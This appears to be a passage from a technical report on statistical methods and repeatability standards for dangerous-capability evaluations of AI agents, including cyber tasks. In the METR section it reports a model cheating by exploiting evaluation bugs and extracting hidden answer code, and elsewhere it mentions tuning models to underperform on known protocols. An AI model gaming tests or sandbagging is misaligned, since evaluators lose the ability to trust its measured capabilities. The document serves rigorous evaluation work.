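Suppose an evaluator makes ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, giving 400 results. If the agent has solved a task in all of its first nine attempts, the tenth result is easy to predict and adds little information. Treating all 400 results as independent gives the wrong standard error for both the suite and the wider population of tasks, as the 40-task example used to plan the number of attempts showed.

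Milletarì and Kundu show the size of the error with simulated data from 20 tasks, with 20 attempts at each and success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1. Grouping the attempts by task and pooling all 400 both gave an average of 48%, but the standard error for the task population was 7.3 percentage points when grouped and 2.5 when pooled. More attempts per task would have made the pooled standard error even smaller, without showing how the agent performs on a new task.

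*When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026) illustrates the problem with a limiting case. Suppose two agents differ on eight tasks, with the first solving six and the second solving the other two. A binomial test gives a *p*-value of 0.29. If both agents produce the same results every time and the evaluator runs each task ten times, the counts become 60 and 20 and the *p*-value falls below 0.0001, although the extra runs add no information.

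*Clustered standard errors* avoid this. Miller takes the difference between each result and the overall average, adds these differences within each cluster, squares the sums and adds them up. With *n* results in total, this is equivalent to

SE = (1/*n*) × √(Σ over clusters of (Σ within the cluster of (*s* − *s̄*))²),

where *s* is one result and *s̄* the average. If results within a cluster tend to agree, their differences add up instead of cancelling, and the standard error grows. On DROP, a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that the clustered standard error was three times the naive one.

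In an agentic suite, the attempts at each task form a cluster. Tasks that share a network or a vulnerability form larger clusters, and the evaluator should use these larger clusters to calculate the standard error. Suppose the 40 tasks come from eight networks with five tasks each, and scores for tasks on the same network have a correlation of 0.5. The standard error for the population then grows by a factor of √(1 + 4 × 0.5), from 5.2 points to 9.0.

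The formula is reliable only with many clusters. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, clustered intervals contained the true value too rarely when there was little data. Using the *t* distribution, which has heavier tails than the normal distribution, helps a little. With five clusters, it raises the multiplier from 1.96 to 2.78. This doesn't help if every task gives the same result, because the standard error is then zero.

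When two agents attempt the same tasks, Miller advises calculating the difference on each task first. Tasks that are hard for one agent are usually hard for the other, so much of the variation between tasks cancels. The standard error of the difference is

√(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2 × SE_A × SE_B × correlation).

If each agent has a standard error of 5.2 points and the correlation between their task scores is 0.6, a lead of 10 points has a 95% confidence interval from 1 to 19. An analyst who ignored the pairing would report an interval from −4 to 24 and miss the difference, because that interval includes zero.

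### Resampling the tasks

A *bootstrap* estimates uncertainty by resampling the tasks. The analyst draws 40 tasks at random from the suite of 40, with replacement, so some appear more than once and others not at all. The analyst includes all of a task's attempts each time it is drawn, recalculates the score, repeats the process a few thousand times and takes the middle 95% of the scores as the interval. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) uses 2,000 such draws for code-writing models with five runs of 99 problems. For a typical model, about three quarters of the variance came from differences between problems, so if the score is meant to represent other problems too, even unlimited runs would reduce its variance by only about a quarter compared with a single run.

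Many analysts then add a second stage, drawing attempts at random within each chosen task. This *hierarchical bootstrap* counts some of the random variation between attempts twice, because the task scores resampled in the first stage already include it, even though the method seems to follow the structure of the data more closely. In the 40-task example, the second stage makes the interval about 9% too wide with two attempts per task and 5% too wide with ten. If the score describes only this suite, the analyst should keep all the tasks and redraw only the attempts. The resulting interval is too narrow, by 29% with two attempts per task and 11% with five, but multiplying its width by √(*K*/(*K* − 1)), where *K* is the number of attempts per task, corrects this.

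The bootstrap is convenient for scores without a simple variance formula, such as a suite's pass@5 or a time horizon, but it is unreliable for small samples. If the agent failed every task, each redrawn suite also contains only failures, and the interval has zero width. Arawjo warns against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items, and most suites of dangerous tasks are smaller than that. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals perform about as badly as normal intervals at small sample sizes.

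### Mixed models and priors

A *generalised linear mixed model* estimates the difficulty of each task along with the ability of the agent. In its simplest form, the chance *pᵢ* of solving task *i* follows

log(*pᵢ* / (1 − *pᵢ*)) = μ + *uᵢ*,

where μ is the agent's ability on a typical task and *uᵢ* is how much easier or harder task *i* is. The model assumes that the values of *uᵢ* follow a normal curve. This assumption supplies information that the raw averages lack, which is why the intervals can be narrower.

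Keller and colleagues tested the approach at NIST on 22 language models and three question-and-answer benchmarks. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, the mixed model gave the narrowest intervals for the broader population of questions. Averaging several trials per question gave wider intervals, and a simple average gave the widest, but all three methods produced similar score estimates. The mixed model's difficulty estimates can also expose faulty tasks. NIST found that the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the language models.

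Those data suit the method better than a typical cyber suite does. Results from 22 models allow a good estimate of how hard each question is, whereas an evaluator with one agent and 40 tasks can estimate difficulty much less precisely. Agents also tend to solve a task nearly always or nearly never, and a single normal curve fits that pattern poorly. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) compared several methods on agent benchmarks and found that they attributed the variance to different sources. Linear models, which ignore that results are only pass or fail, mostly attributed it to unexplained noise, while mixed models for binary results attributed much more of it to the tasks and the AI models tested. On several benchmarks, the Bayesian interval for the variance between AI models reached zero, so the data did not establish that those models differed. The conventional analysis hid this uncertainty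 because it gave only a single value for that variance.

Luettgau and colleagues add priors and several levels of grouping to a mixed model, such as attempts within tasks and tasks within domains. Their framework uses *partial pooling*, which pulls the estimate for a domain with little data towards the average of all domains. This makes estimates steadier, and they recommend it for evaluations with fewer than 20 results. The software finds plausible values by running four long random simulations, and the analyst has to check that all four reach the same answer before trusting the result.

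Partial pooling pulls each domain's estimate toward the overall average, which is a drawback in danger assessments because the most important domain may be the one in which the agent does unusually well. In their first example, the prior puts the typical spread between domains at about 0.1 on the log-odds scale, which is only 2 or 3 percentage points near a 50% success rate. If the spread were exactly 0.1, ten attempts in a domain would move its estimate only about 2% of the way from the overall average to the observed rate. The example had more than 8,000 results, enough to outweigh the prior, and the estimated success rates for Claude 3.5 Sonnet were 47% on coding and 84% on reasoning. With ten attempts per domain, the same prior could hide a gap that large. Evaluators should repeat the analysis with a wider prior and report the unpooled count for each critical task.

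The framework's advantage over simpler tests is sometimes smaller than advertised. *HiBayES*, the AI Security Institute's web summary of the paper, reports that the method found no meaningful difference between two models where conventional tests had found significant differences. In the paper itself, however, the intervals for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet do not overlap on either of the two benchmarks where conventional tests found significant differences, so the two methods agree.

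### When attempts vary more than chance allows

A *beta-binomial* model lets the success rate vary according to a beta distribution, rather than assuming it is constant as a binomial model does. The beta distribution can have one peak in the middle or be concentrated near 0 and 1. If its parameters are α and β, the correlation between two attempts that share a rate is 1/(α + β + 1).

Several studies found that the beta-binomial model fits repeated tests better than a binomial model. Luettgau and colleagues compared the two on 165 GAIA tasks, with ten attempts per task for each configuration, and found that most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1. *HoF-Bench* (2026), which tests whether AI models can rediscover real software vulnerabilities, reports that the beta-binomial model led by 155 units, with a standard error of 21, on a measure of how well each statistical model predicts unseen results.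 Buran and Čadek, in *Benchmarks as Random Variables*, found the same advantage on mathematics problems and on Toolathlon, an agentic benchmark. The ranking of agents barely changed, but standard methods substantially underestimated the uncertainty.

The cause of the extra variation is harder to establish. Attempts may agree because they share a fault, such as a slow server that afternoon, or because this agent finds this task easier than its overall ability would suggest. A single batch of attempts per task cannot distinguish these explanations. A shared fault widens the interval for a single task. If it gave attempts a correlation of 0.2, ten of them would provide as much information as 3.6 independent ones, and the interval for three successes in ten would widen from 11–60% to about 6–75%. If the agent instead has its own steady success rate on that task, the Wilson interval remains correct.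 Spreading attempts over several days and comparing the daily results can distinguish the two.

The beta-binomial model also predicts how the score rises with retries:

pass@k = 1 − [β/(α + β)] × [(β + 1)/(α + β + 1)] × … × [(β + *k* − 1)/(α + β + *k* − 1)].

Suppose the average success rate is 30% and the correlation is 0.74, the median that *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* reports for one of its prompts. Pass@5 is then 42%, half the 83% it would be if every task had the same success rate. The same formula puts pass@117 at 58%, but that figure is unreliable because five runs are too few to distinguish a task with a 1% success rate from an impossible one. The prediction for 117 attempts therefore depends almost entirely on the assumed shape of the curve.

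| Method | Main assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Clustered standard error | Many independent clusters | Few clusters, or the same result on every task |
| Bootstrap over whole tasks | The suite resembles the wider population | Small suites, or the same result on every task |
| Mixed model | Task difficulties follow a normal curve | Few tasks, or tasks that agents always or never solve |
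| HiBayES | A suitable prior for each level of grouping | A prior too strong for the amount of data |
| Beta-binomial model | Success rates follow a beta distribution | Few attempts per task, or extrapolation to many retries |

For most evaluators of dangerous capabilities, the best plan is to publish a Wilson interval for each critical task and an interval computed from task averages for the whole suite. They can then check these intervals against a more complex model. If the results differ greatly, the data are probably too sparse to support either.

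### Adding the grader's errors

All these methods treat each pass or fail as correct. If a language model does the grading, its errors add uncertainty that more attempts cannot remove. Researchers often check the autograder against people on a small sample, report high agreement and then analyse only the automatic grades. Arawjo found that this can produce false findings even when agreement is high, and that for many agreement measures on numerical grades the risk is highest when agreement is "almost perfect". Such a check misses a small but consistent bias towards one agent, which then becomes statistically significant in a large sample.

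Arawjo recommends *prediction-powered inference*, which uses the human grades to correct the automatic ones. In its basic form, the estimate is the average automatic grade over all attempts plus the average difference between human and automatic grades in the checked sample.

Suppose an autograder passes 120 of 400 attempts, or 30%, and people regrade a random 50. They reject three that the autograder passed and accept one that it failed, so the correction is −2/50, or −4 percentage points, and the estimate falls to 26%. The correction has a standard error of about 4 points, more than twice the error from luck in the 40-task example. Checking another 50 grades would reduce the uncertainty more than running another 400 attempts.

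### What METR's intervals leave out

METR (2026), a research organisation that tests advanced AI models, summarises its results as a 50% time horizon. METR records how long skilled people need for each task and fits a curve of the form

log(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = *b* × (log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*),

where *P* is the agent's chance of solving a task that takes a person *t* hours. The horizon *h* is the length at which the curve crosses 50%, and *b* describes how fast success falls as tasks get longer. METR obtains its intervals from a bootstrap that redraws groups of related tasks, single tasks and attempts.

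| Model | Treatment of cheating | Horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Standard | 2.7 hours | 1.3 to 5.8 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Standard | At least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counted as failure (standard) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

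The interval for Mythos Preview is wide because the suite has few tasks as long as its horizon. When a model solves most tasks of every length, METR has to extend the curve beyond the data to find where it crosses 50%, so small changes in the slope change the horizon a lot. Suppose a model solves 80% of four-hour tasks. Its horizon is 27 hours if the slope *b* is 0.5 and 98 hours if *b* is 0.3. More attempts at the existing tasks would hardly narrow the interval, since METR needs longer tasks.

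For GPT-5.6 Sol, the choice of how to score cheating changed the estimate more than you would expect from the interval around METR's standard figure. METR defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the evaluation environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same scaffold. It noted that the wording of prompts and instructions can also affect how often models cheat.

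Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model solved the task in the intended way, and it underestimates the model's ability if the model could have solved the task honestly but chose the shortcut. Counting it as success measures how often the model got the result by any means, which is relevant to an attacker only if the same shortcut would exist outside the test. When METR discarded the cheating attempts, it had no data on several long tasks that would have been informative, and the upper limit rose to more than a year of continuous work.

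METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used the long-term trend and other benchmark results that OpenAI had shared to conclude that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art. It also judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research. That conclusion is reasonable, but it rests on a judgement about several kinds of evidence, and the intervals in the table do not measure its uncertainty.

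The intervals also don't account for errors in the human times, the choice of curve, weak elicitation and differences between the test tasks and real work. An evaluator can show such uncertainties by repeating the calculation under each reasonable choice and publishing all the results, as METR did for cheating.

### Using an interval with a threshold

Safety frameworks often describe a threshold as a single level, but the evaluator's result is a range. Luettgau and colleagues note that if the threshold were 25% correct, hardly anyone would regard 24.9% as harmless and 25.1% as dangerous. They argue for rules based on probability.

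If every rate was equally plausible beforehand, then after three successes in ten runs there is a 71% chance that the true rate is above 25% and an 11% chance that it is above 50%. A developer could decide in advance to apply the extra safeguards if the chance that the true rate is above the threshold exceeds, say, 10%. A simpler rule is to apply them unless the upper limit of the interval is below the threshold. With the Wilson interval and a threshold of 25%, the developer would still apply the safeguards after ten failures in ten runs, because the upper limit is 28%, but not after twelve failures in twelve runs.

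Under this rule, uncertainty counts against the developer, who can reduce it by paying for more attempts. If safeguards applied only when the lower limit exceeded the threshold, a developer could avoid them by running a small test.

### A model report

Published results seldom include enough information for such decisions. Arawjo cites a review in which only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers reported any statistics. Miller recommends reporting every score with its standard error and the number of questions and clusters, and adding the correlation between the two models' results when comparing models. Reports of agentic tests need more information than this because so many parts of the set-up affect the score.

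The following report describes an invented test of eight cyber tasks. Task H, the takeover of a whole network, matters most for the capability threshold, so the evaluator ran 60 attempts at it and ten at each of the others.

| Task | Successes | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 of 10 | 72% to 100% |
| B | 9 of 10 | 60% to 98% |
| C | 7 of 10 | 40% to 89% |
| D | 4 of 10 | 17% to 69% |
| E | 3 of 10 | 11% to 60% |
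| F | 1 of 10 | 2% to 40% |
| G | 0 of 10 | 0% to 28% |
| H | 0 of 60 | 0% to 6% |

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target quantity | Pass@1, averaged over these eight tasks; pass@5 for an attacker with five independent tries; no claim about other networks |
| Main result | Pass@1 of 42.5% (35% to 50%) |
| Second result | Pass@5 of 67% (57% to 77%) |
| Method | Average of the task rates; normal intervals from the variance within tasks |
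| Attempts | 144 started, 130 scored; four hit host crashes and ten at task F came before the repair of a leaked flag; all 14 repeated |
| Refusals | 2 of 130, scored as failures |
| Model | Exact checkpoint name, provider and dates of all attempts |
| Set-up | Versions of scaffold, prompt, grader and environment images; temperature 1.0 |
| Budget | 100 million tokens per attempt, no time limit |
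| Grading | Automatic comparison of flags; two people read the transcript of every success |
| Different analysis | Bayesian model with a uniform prior for each task: 36% to 50% |
| Double budget, ten attempts each | Task F: 3 successes; task G: 1; task H: 0 |
| Withheld | Task descriptions, flags, attack code and full transcripts |

The counts by task let readers check the main result and calculate others. Pooling all 130 attempts would give only 26%, because task H accounts for nearly half of them.

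The interval for pass@5 should carry a warning that it treats tasks G and H as impossible, because they had no successes and their estimated variance is therefore zero. If the agent's true rate on task G were 10%, the suite's true pass@5 would be 5 points higher. The agent solved task G once in the test with double the budget, which suggests that its true rate is above zero. The report should present that success prominently.

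The upper limit on Task H's success rate is 6%, so an attacker with five tries could have up to a 27% chance of success. It is accurate to say that the model "failed to take over the network in 60 attempts", but not that it "cannot take over the network".

Some details have to stay secret, since a transcript of a successful attack could serve as instructions and a published flag would spoil the task for later tests. The report can usually include the counts, intervals, budgets and reasons for exclusions, because readers can understand them without knowing what "task E" contains. An independent reviewer with access to the withheld material can check the grading and the exclusions, and the report should name that reviewer.

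An evaluation report should also state who could change the text before publication. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR said it had not changed its conclusions or tone in response, but that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on confidential information. METR therefore advised readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

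## What repeatability a test standard can require

A good model report lets readers check one evaluator's calculations. If a law, a contract or a developer's safety policy depends on the result, someone also has to decide how closely a second evaluator's result must match the first. A standard could require identical trajectories, success rates that agree within a stated tolerance, or only the same decision about whether the model crosses a capability threshold.

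### Three levels of agreement

To produce the same trajectory twice, an evaluator needs the model's weights, the same type of GPU, batch-invariant inference, a recorded seed for each attempt and an environment that always returns the same text. The environment may be the hardest to control, because ordinary command output contains times, process numbers and temporary file names. If one of these differs, the model reads different text and may write a different command. Nobody can guarantee identical trajectories for a closed model through a provider that doesn't guarantee repeatable output. A standard that required them would exclude most leading models or leave their developers as the only people able to run the test.

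Matching trajectories would also be weak evidence of how dangerous a model is, since a fixed seed can repeat an atypical failure. But they show that a transcript is genuine, so a standard could reasonably require exact replay of a few attempts as an audit check where the weights are available.

A standard can realistically require two laboratories' success rates to agree within a tolerance, including for closed models, as long as the developer keeps the checkpoint and serving settings unchanged and both laboratories can restore the same environment.

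For safety, it matters most that laboratories reach the same decision, which can be easier or harder than measuring the same success rate. If the threshold is a 20% success rate, two laboratories that measure 60% and 90% reach the same decision, but two that measure 19% and 21% may not.

| Requirement | Who could meet it | What agreement shows |
|---|---|---|
| Identical trajectories | Evaluators with the weights, the same hardware and a fully controlled environment | The transcript is genuine |
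| Success rates within a tolerance | Evaluators with the same checkpoint and environment, and enough attempts | The two set-ups behave alike |
| The same decision | Evaluators with a common decision rule, if the agent is far enough from the threshold | The outcome does not depend on who ran the test |

### How far apart two results may be

ISO 5725 defines a *repeatability limit*. When one laboratory repeats a test under the same conditions, two results should differ by no more than this limit 95% of the time. If single results have a standard deviation of *s*, the difference between two independent results has a standard deviation of √2 × *s*. For a normal distribution, the limit is therefore

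*r* = 1.96 × √2 × *s* ≈ 2.8 *s*.

In the earlier example of a 40-task suite, single-run scores had a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points. Two single runs may therefore differ by about 15 points even when nothing is wrong. The average of five runs has a standard deviation of 2.4 points, so two such averages should differ by less than 7. To keep the difference within 5 points, each laboratory would need to average nine runs.

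For a single task, the limit depends on the agent's success rate and the number of attempts. The values for ten attempts are rough because the normal curve is a poor fit for so few results.

| Attempts by each laboratory | True rate 10% | True rate 30% | True rate 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26 points | 40 points | 44 points |
| 50 | 12 | 18 | 20 |
| 100 | 8 | 13 | 14 |
| 200 | 6 | 9 | 10 |

If two laboratories each run ten attempts and the true success rate is 30%, one could count one success and the other five, and their results would still be within the limit. Passing such a check therefore means very little. A standard should fix the number of attempts first and calculate the tolerance from it. Otherwise, a laboratory could make agreement easier by running fewer attempts.

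A faulty task can also widen the tolerance. METR (2024) treats very high variance between runs as a possible sign of a problem in its guidelines on elicitation, and gives the example of scores of 0, 9, 1, 2, 0 and 8 on a ten-point task. The instructions might have two plausible readings, the environment might crash, or a lucky guess might earn most of the points. An evaluator who calculated *s* from those scores without checking for such faults would get a limit of about 11 points on a ten-point scale, so no second result could fail the comparison.

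Two laboratories normally differ in more than luck. ISO 5725 describes this with a second variance, *s*_L², for the differences between laboratories. If each laboratory reports the average of *n* runs, the limit for the difference between their results becomes

2.8 × √(*s*_L² + *s*²/*n*).

Suppose two laboratories use different scaffolds and prompts on the same 40-task suite, and these choices alone produce a standard deviation of 8 points between laboratories' scores. Their five-run averages may then differ by 23 points, and even unlimited runs would reduce this only to 22.

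### When two laboratories reach different decisions

A simple rule for dangerous tasks is to treat the agent as capable if any of ten attempts succeeds. An agent with a 10% success rate fails all ten attempts 35% of the time and succeeds at least once 65% of the time. Two laboratories that each make ten attempts will therefore disagree 45% of the time (2 × 0.35 × 0.65), even with identical set-ups.

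With 50 attempts each, they would disagree about this agent only 1% of the time. But they would disagree half the time about an agent that succeeds 1.4% of the time, which ten attempts would usually have missed. The "any success" rule has a hidden threshold that falls as the number of attempts rises. If one laboratory makes ten attempts and another makes 50, an agent that succeeds 3% of the time will trigger the rule 26% of the time at the first and 78% at the second. The rule is therefore usable only with a fixed number of attempts.

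The rule that an agent is cleared only if its upper confidence bound is below the threshold makes that threshold explicit. Suppose the threshold is a success rate of 20%, and each laboratory uses the exact one-sided 95% bound. Ten attempts are then too few to clear any agent. The table shows how often two laboratories would disagree if they ran more attempts.

| Attempts by each laboratory | Most successes that still clear the agent | Disagreement if the true rate is 5% | 10% | 20% |
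|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 0 | 50% | 35% | 8% |
| 50 | 5 | 7% | 47% | 9% |
| 100 | 13 | Under 1% | 22% | 9% |
| 200 | 30 | Under 1% | 2% | 8% |

No number of attempts can eliminate disagreement between laboratories, because there is always some success rate at which an agent has an even chance of being cleared. That rate is about 5% with 14 attempts and about 15% with 200. More attempts move that rate closer to the threshold and narrow the range of agents on which laboratories are likely to disagree.

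The rule also determines who is harmed by the remaining errors. If a laboratory wrongly clears a dangerous agent, those harmed are the victims of later attacks. If it wrongly refuses to clear a weaker one, the developer faces delay and pays for extra safeguards, and legitimate users may lose access. Under the confidence-bound rule, a laboratory clears an agent at the threshold at most 5% of the time. Most disagreements therefore concern agents below the threshold, where the burden falls on the developer.

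That protection weakens if the developer can choose among laboratories. If five laboratories each run 50 attempts, there is a 22% chance that at least one will clear an agent whose true rate is exactly 20%. A standard can prevent this by requiring the developer to register every test in advance and by basing the decision on all the results.

A margin around the threshold makes laboratories less likely to contradict each other. With 100 attempts and the same 20% threshold, a laboratory could clear the agent after 13 or fewer successes, declare it above the threshold after 28 or more, and call anything in between unresolved. For an agent with a true success rate of 20%, two laboratories would reach opposite verdicts only 0.3% of the time, compared with about half the time if both simply checked for at least 20 successes. However, each laboratory would call this agent unresolved 92% of the time.

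The standard then needs a default for unresolved results. If the developer must apply safeguards in the meantime, the practical outcome is the same as under the confidence-bound rule, but the report no longer states that the agent has been shown to exceed the threshold.

Evaluators can set a separate margin for errors that repeated runs don't reduce. If they think better elicitation could double the success rate, they might require an upper bound below 10% instead of 20%. The smallest test that could clear an agent would then need 29 runs, all failures, instead of 14.

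### What current guidance requires

The closest published text to such a rule is METR's example protocol (March 2024) for testing whether a model could carry out harmful tasks on its own. If a safety argument requires 95% confidence that the model is below a threshold, and the interval after one run of the suite includes that threshold, the evaluator can either repeat the whole suite until the interval lies below the threshold, with a correction for early stopping, or treat the model as above the threshold.

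Without the correction, an evaluator who checked the confidence-bound rule after 50, 100, 150 and 200 attempts and stopped at the first favourable result would clear an agent exactly at the 20% threshold roughly 11% of the time instead of 5%. METR also advises evaluators to adjust the measured score for further elicitation or training before comparing it with the threshold. The protocol is labelled version 0.1 and recommends no general set of thresholds.

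The European Commission's *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, has more legal weight. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology describes it as a voluntary tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code's safety and security chapter covers the models that pose the largest risks, and Appendix 3 commits signatories to evaluations with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility.

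The European Commission defines reproducibility as the ability to obtain "consistent" results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions, but gives no figure for how close results must be to count as consistent. In measurement science, this definition is closer to repeatability because the conditions stay the same. A signatory may show reproducibility by having a third party successfully repeat the test. It could also offer evidence without anyone having repeated the test, since the examples include giving the EU's AI Office enough data, code and documentation, or using public interfaces and standard tools.

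The Code also lists large enough samples, statistical power and re-running evaluations several times under different conditions as examples of internal validity. It makes repetition more practical by requiring that evaluation teams have enough computing power for long runs and re-runs, and it describes at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations.

Run-to-run variance can also affect whether a model needs independent external evaluation. The European Commission exempts a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. Among other conditions, its scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks must all be lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error". If a new model were exactly as capable as the reference, and each of five benchmark comparisons were an independent coin toss, it would score lower on all five only 3% of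 the time. Developers may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk, but they must also allow a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement error. The Code doesn't specify the size of these margins, so two developers with the same scores could reach different conclusions.

In the United States, NIST announced draft voluntary guidance, NIST AI 800-2, on 30 January 2026 (*Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*). The draft covers automated benchmark tests of language models and agent systems. Comments closed on 31 March, and NIST does not appear to have published a final version by early October. According to *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), the draft recommends that evaluators give confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond the benchmark's scope.

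In *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), a Princeton University group that includes Rabanser and Kapoor objects that the draft treats the number of trials per task mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The group wants repeated runs to be a basic requirement, and uses five runs per task in its own work. Its main argument is that two agents with the same average can fail in different ways. Users can plan around an agent that always fails the same tasks, but not around one that fails different tasks each time. The group also asks evaluators to publish each task's variance across runs.

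That argument comes from product reliability, but the distinction also matters for dangerous capabilities, because retries help an attacker only if failures vary between attempts. Five attempts are too few for a task on which a safety decision depends, since an agent that succeeds 10% of the time will fail all five 59% of the time. A standard could require five attempts at ordinary tasks and a higher number, derived from the threshold, at critical ones.

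In its July 2026 best-practice document, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends running several trials per item and registering the research plan before collecting data. The document does not cover agentic evaluations. For those, it refers readers to the NIST draft, METR's protocol and academic papers, including the Princeton group's. Evaluators of agents therefore have to assemble their own method from these sources.

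A newer NIST draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), covers agents and introduces a four-stage method for designing assessments around an organisation's own needs. Two organisations could follow it correctly and end up with different tests. That may suit a company checking a product, but a regulator who wants two laboratories to agree would still have to specify the test. In its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026), The Box Commons asks NIST to address certification directly, because evaluation results increasingly inform regulatory compliance and insurance.

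### The joint testing exercise

In 2025, members of the International Network ran their third joint exercise on AI evaluation, this one on testing agents. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* describes the cyber portion, in which teams from the UK, Australia and the EU AI Office tested two open-weight models on two public cyber suites, Cybench and Intercode. The teams started from a common baseline of temperature 0.7, ten attempts per task and a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Each team then varied some of the settings.

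This is the right design for measuring agreement between laboratories, because the common baseline lets them look for differences before anyone changes a setting. If Cybench's 40 tasks are as noisy as those in the earlier example, two teams with ten attempts per task should agree within about 5 points 95% of the time. A larger gap would suggest that their set-ups differed in some way they missed. But the exercise focused on methods, and UK AISI's summary doesn't compare the teams' baseline scores, so it doesn't show how closely their results agree. The exercise does show that several institutes can coordinate on a protocol.

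The variations revealed some weaknesses of a common protocol. One model's accuracy fell as the temperature rose, while the other's hardly changed, so any single temperature could favour one of them. Doubling the limit to 5 million tokens added almost no successes, but a standard based on that finding would soon have been outdated, because no model that AISI later tested on "The Last Ones" finished with fewer than 30 million tokens.

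The models also ran into faults in the virtual machines on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed. UK AISI notes that the models could still have solved these tasks with other strategies, but the faults may have lowered the scores. Laboratories that use the same environment are exposed to the same faults, so they may agree closely on a score that is too low.

Another part of the exercise, led by Singapore, tested whether agents leaked sensitive information or assisted with fraud. It used about 1,500 tasks in nine languages, with language models as graders. One grader disagreed with human reviewers in about 23% of cases and the other in about 28%, and for most languages they were more lenient than the humans. In the extreme case where every disagreement was lenient, a 40% pass rate from human reviewers would become 63% with the first grader and 68% with the second. Laboratories that want comparable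 scores therefore have to use the same grader and check it against people.

UK AISI points out that the cyber part had few models, few variations and limited statistical power. The cyber results on temperature and token limits are useful warnings, but too narrow to use for setting values in a standard.

### A fixed protocol or the strongest elicitation

Evaluators disagree about whether a standard should prescribe the scaffold, prompt and budget. If it does, every laboratory runs every model in the same way, so a difference between two models can't come from one team's better scaffold, and a regulator can compare this year's score with last year's. It is also much easier for an auditor to check whether an evaluator followed fixed instructions than whether an evaluator who was told to "try hard" did so.

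One argument for using the strongest available elicitation is that an attacker will not follow the protocol. A standard that had prescribed the weaker of the two scaffolds tested with Devstral-2 would have produced repeatable scores far below what the model could do. A fixed protocol may also suit one model better than another, which would make the comparison unfair even though the conditions are equal. Finally, developers who know the protocol can tune a model to do badly under it, which is one reason METR gives for active elicitation.

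Current texts lean towards strong elicitation for dangerous capabilities. The European Commission commits signatories to methods that are at least state-of-the-art and match the abilities of the relevant attackers. METR tells evaluators to use the highest-performing version of the model and scaffold. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science takes a middle position, holding that grading should always be comparable but that whether prompts and settings must be identical depends on the purpose of the test.

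The main objection is that a score obtained this way depends on the evaluator's skill and effort as well as the model. One team may spend a week on the scaffold and another three months. "State of the art" also changes over time, and developers apply it differently. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), which compares eight developers' practices with the Code's requirements, lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and pass@5 scores in some weapons-related tests. Each is a reasonable way to elicit more capability, but one company's pass@5 score can't be compared directly with another's pass@1.

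Whether a fixed protocol is enough depends largely on how the score will be used. A fixed protocol gives a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. If the model exceeds the threshold under the protocol, and the successes are genuine, nobody needs to search for a better scaffold before requiring safeguards. If the model stays below the threshold, the protocol may just have been weak, so a claim of safety requires a serious attempt at stronger elicitation. A standard can therefore start with the fixed protocol and require stronger elicitation only from a developer who wants to rely on a low score.

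### Freezing and repeating the strongest set-up found

A test standard can also combine the two approaches. Each laboratory uses the tuning tasks to search for the strongest set-up, freezes it, and measures it with fresh attempts on the evaluation tasks. It then gives the complete set-up to the other laboratory, which repeats the measurement.

Suppose two laboratories each make 100 attempts at a critical task that neither used for tuning.

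| | Laboratory A runs it | Laboratory B runs it |
|---|---|---|
| A's set-up | 24 successes | 19 successes |
| B's set-up | 35 successes | 38 successes |

The two laboratories' results differ by 5 points on A's set-up and 3 points on B's, well within the limits for 100 attempts, so each laboratory can reproduce the other's measurement. If each had published only the result from its own set-up, readers would have seen 24% and 38%. They would not have known whether the laboratory or the set-up caused the 14-point gap, which slightly exceeds the limit of about 13. The exchange shows that B's set-up caused it. The safety decision should use the results for that set-up, 73 successes in 200 attempts, because an attacker could build something similar.

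The exchange makes the measurement repeatable, but the search for a good set-up still depends on skill. A third team might find one that succeeds half the time. METR asks evaluators to declare that they don't think another team could easily improve their result by much. It recommends testing these declarations afterwards by having another team try. A standards body could collect the outcomes, learn how much later teams usually improve the results, and use that data to set the margin for weak elicitation.

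Strict freezing conflicts with another part of the same guidelines, which lets evaluators fix a "spurious" failure during the final test and repeat the attempt, or even count the failure as a success. METR distinguishes spurious failures, such as a refusal or a prompt that the scaffold accidentally cut short, from real limits of ability. Correcting them makes sense for an estimate of danger, since an attacker could fix the same problem, but two teams may classify the same failure differently. Publishing the score with and without these corrections keeps the frozen result repeatable and shows how much the score depends on judgement. A third party can use the transcripts to review the classification, as METR suggests.

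Publishing the details of a set-up that makes a model much better at attacking networks would also help attackers, so the laboratories should exchange them confidentially and publish only a general description. The strongest set-up for this year's model may also be a poor choice for next year's, so the laboratories still need to run a fixed baseline alongside it to compare results over time.

### Cost, secret tasks and withdrawn models

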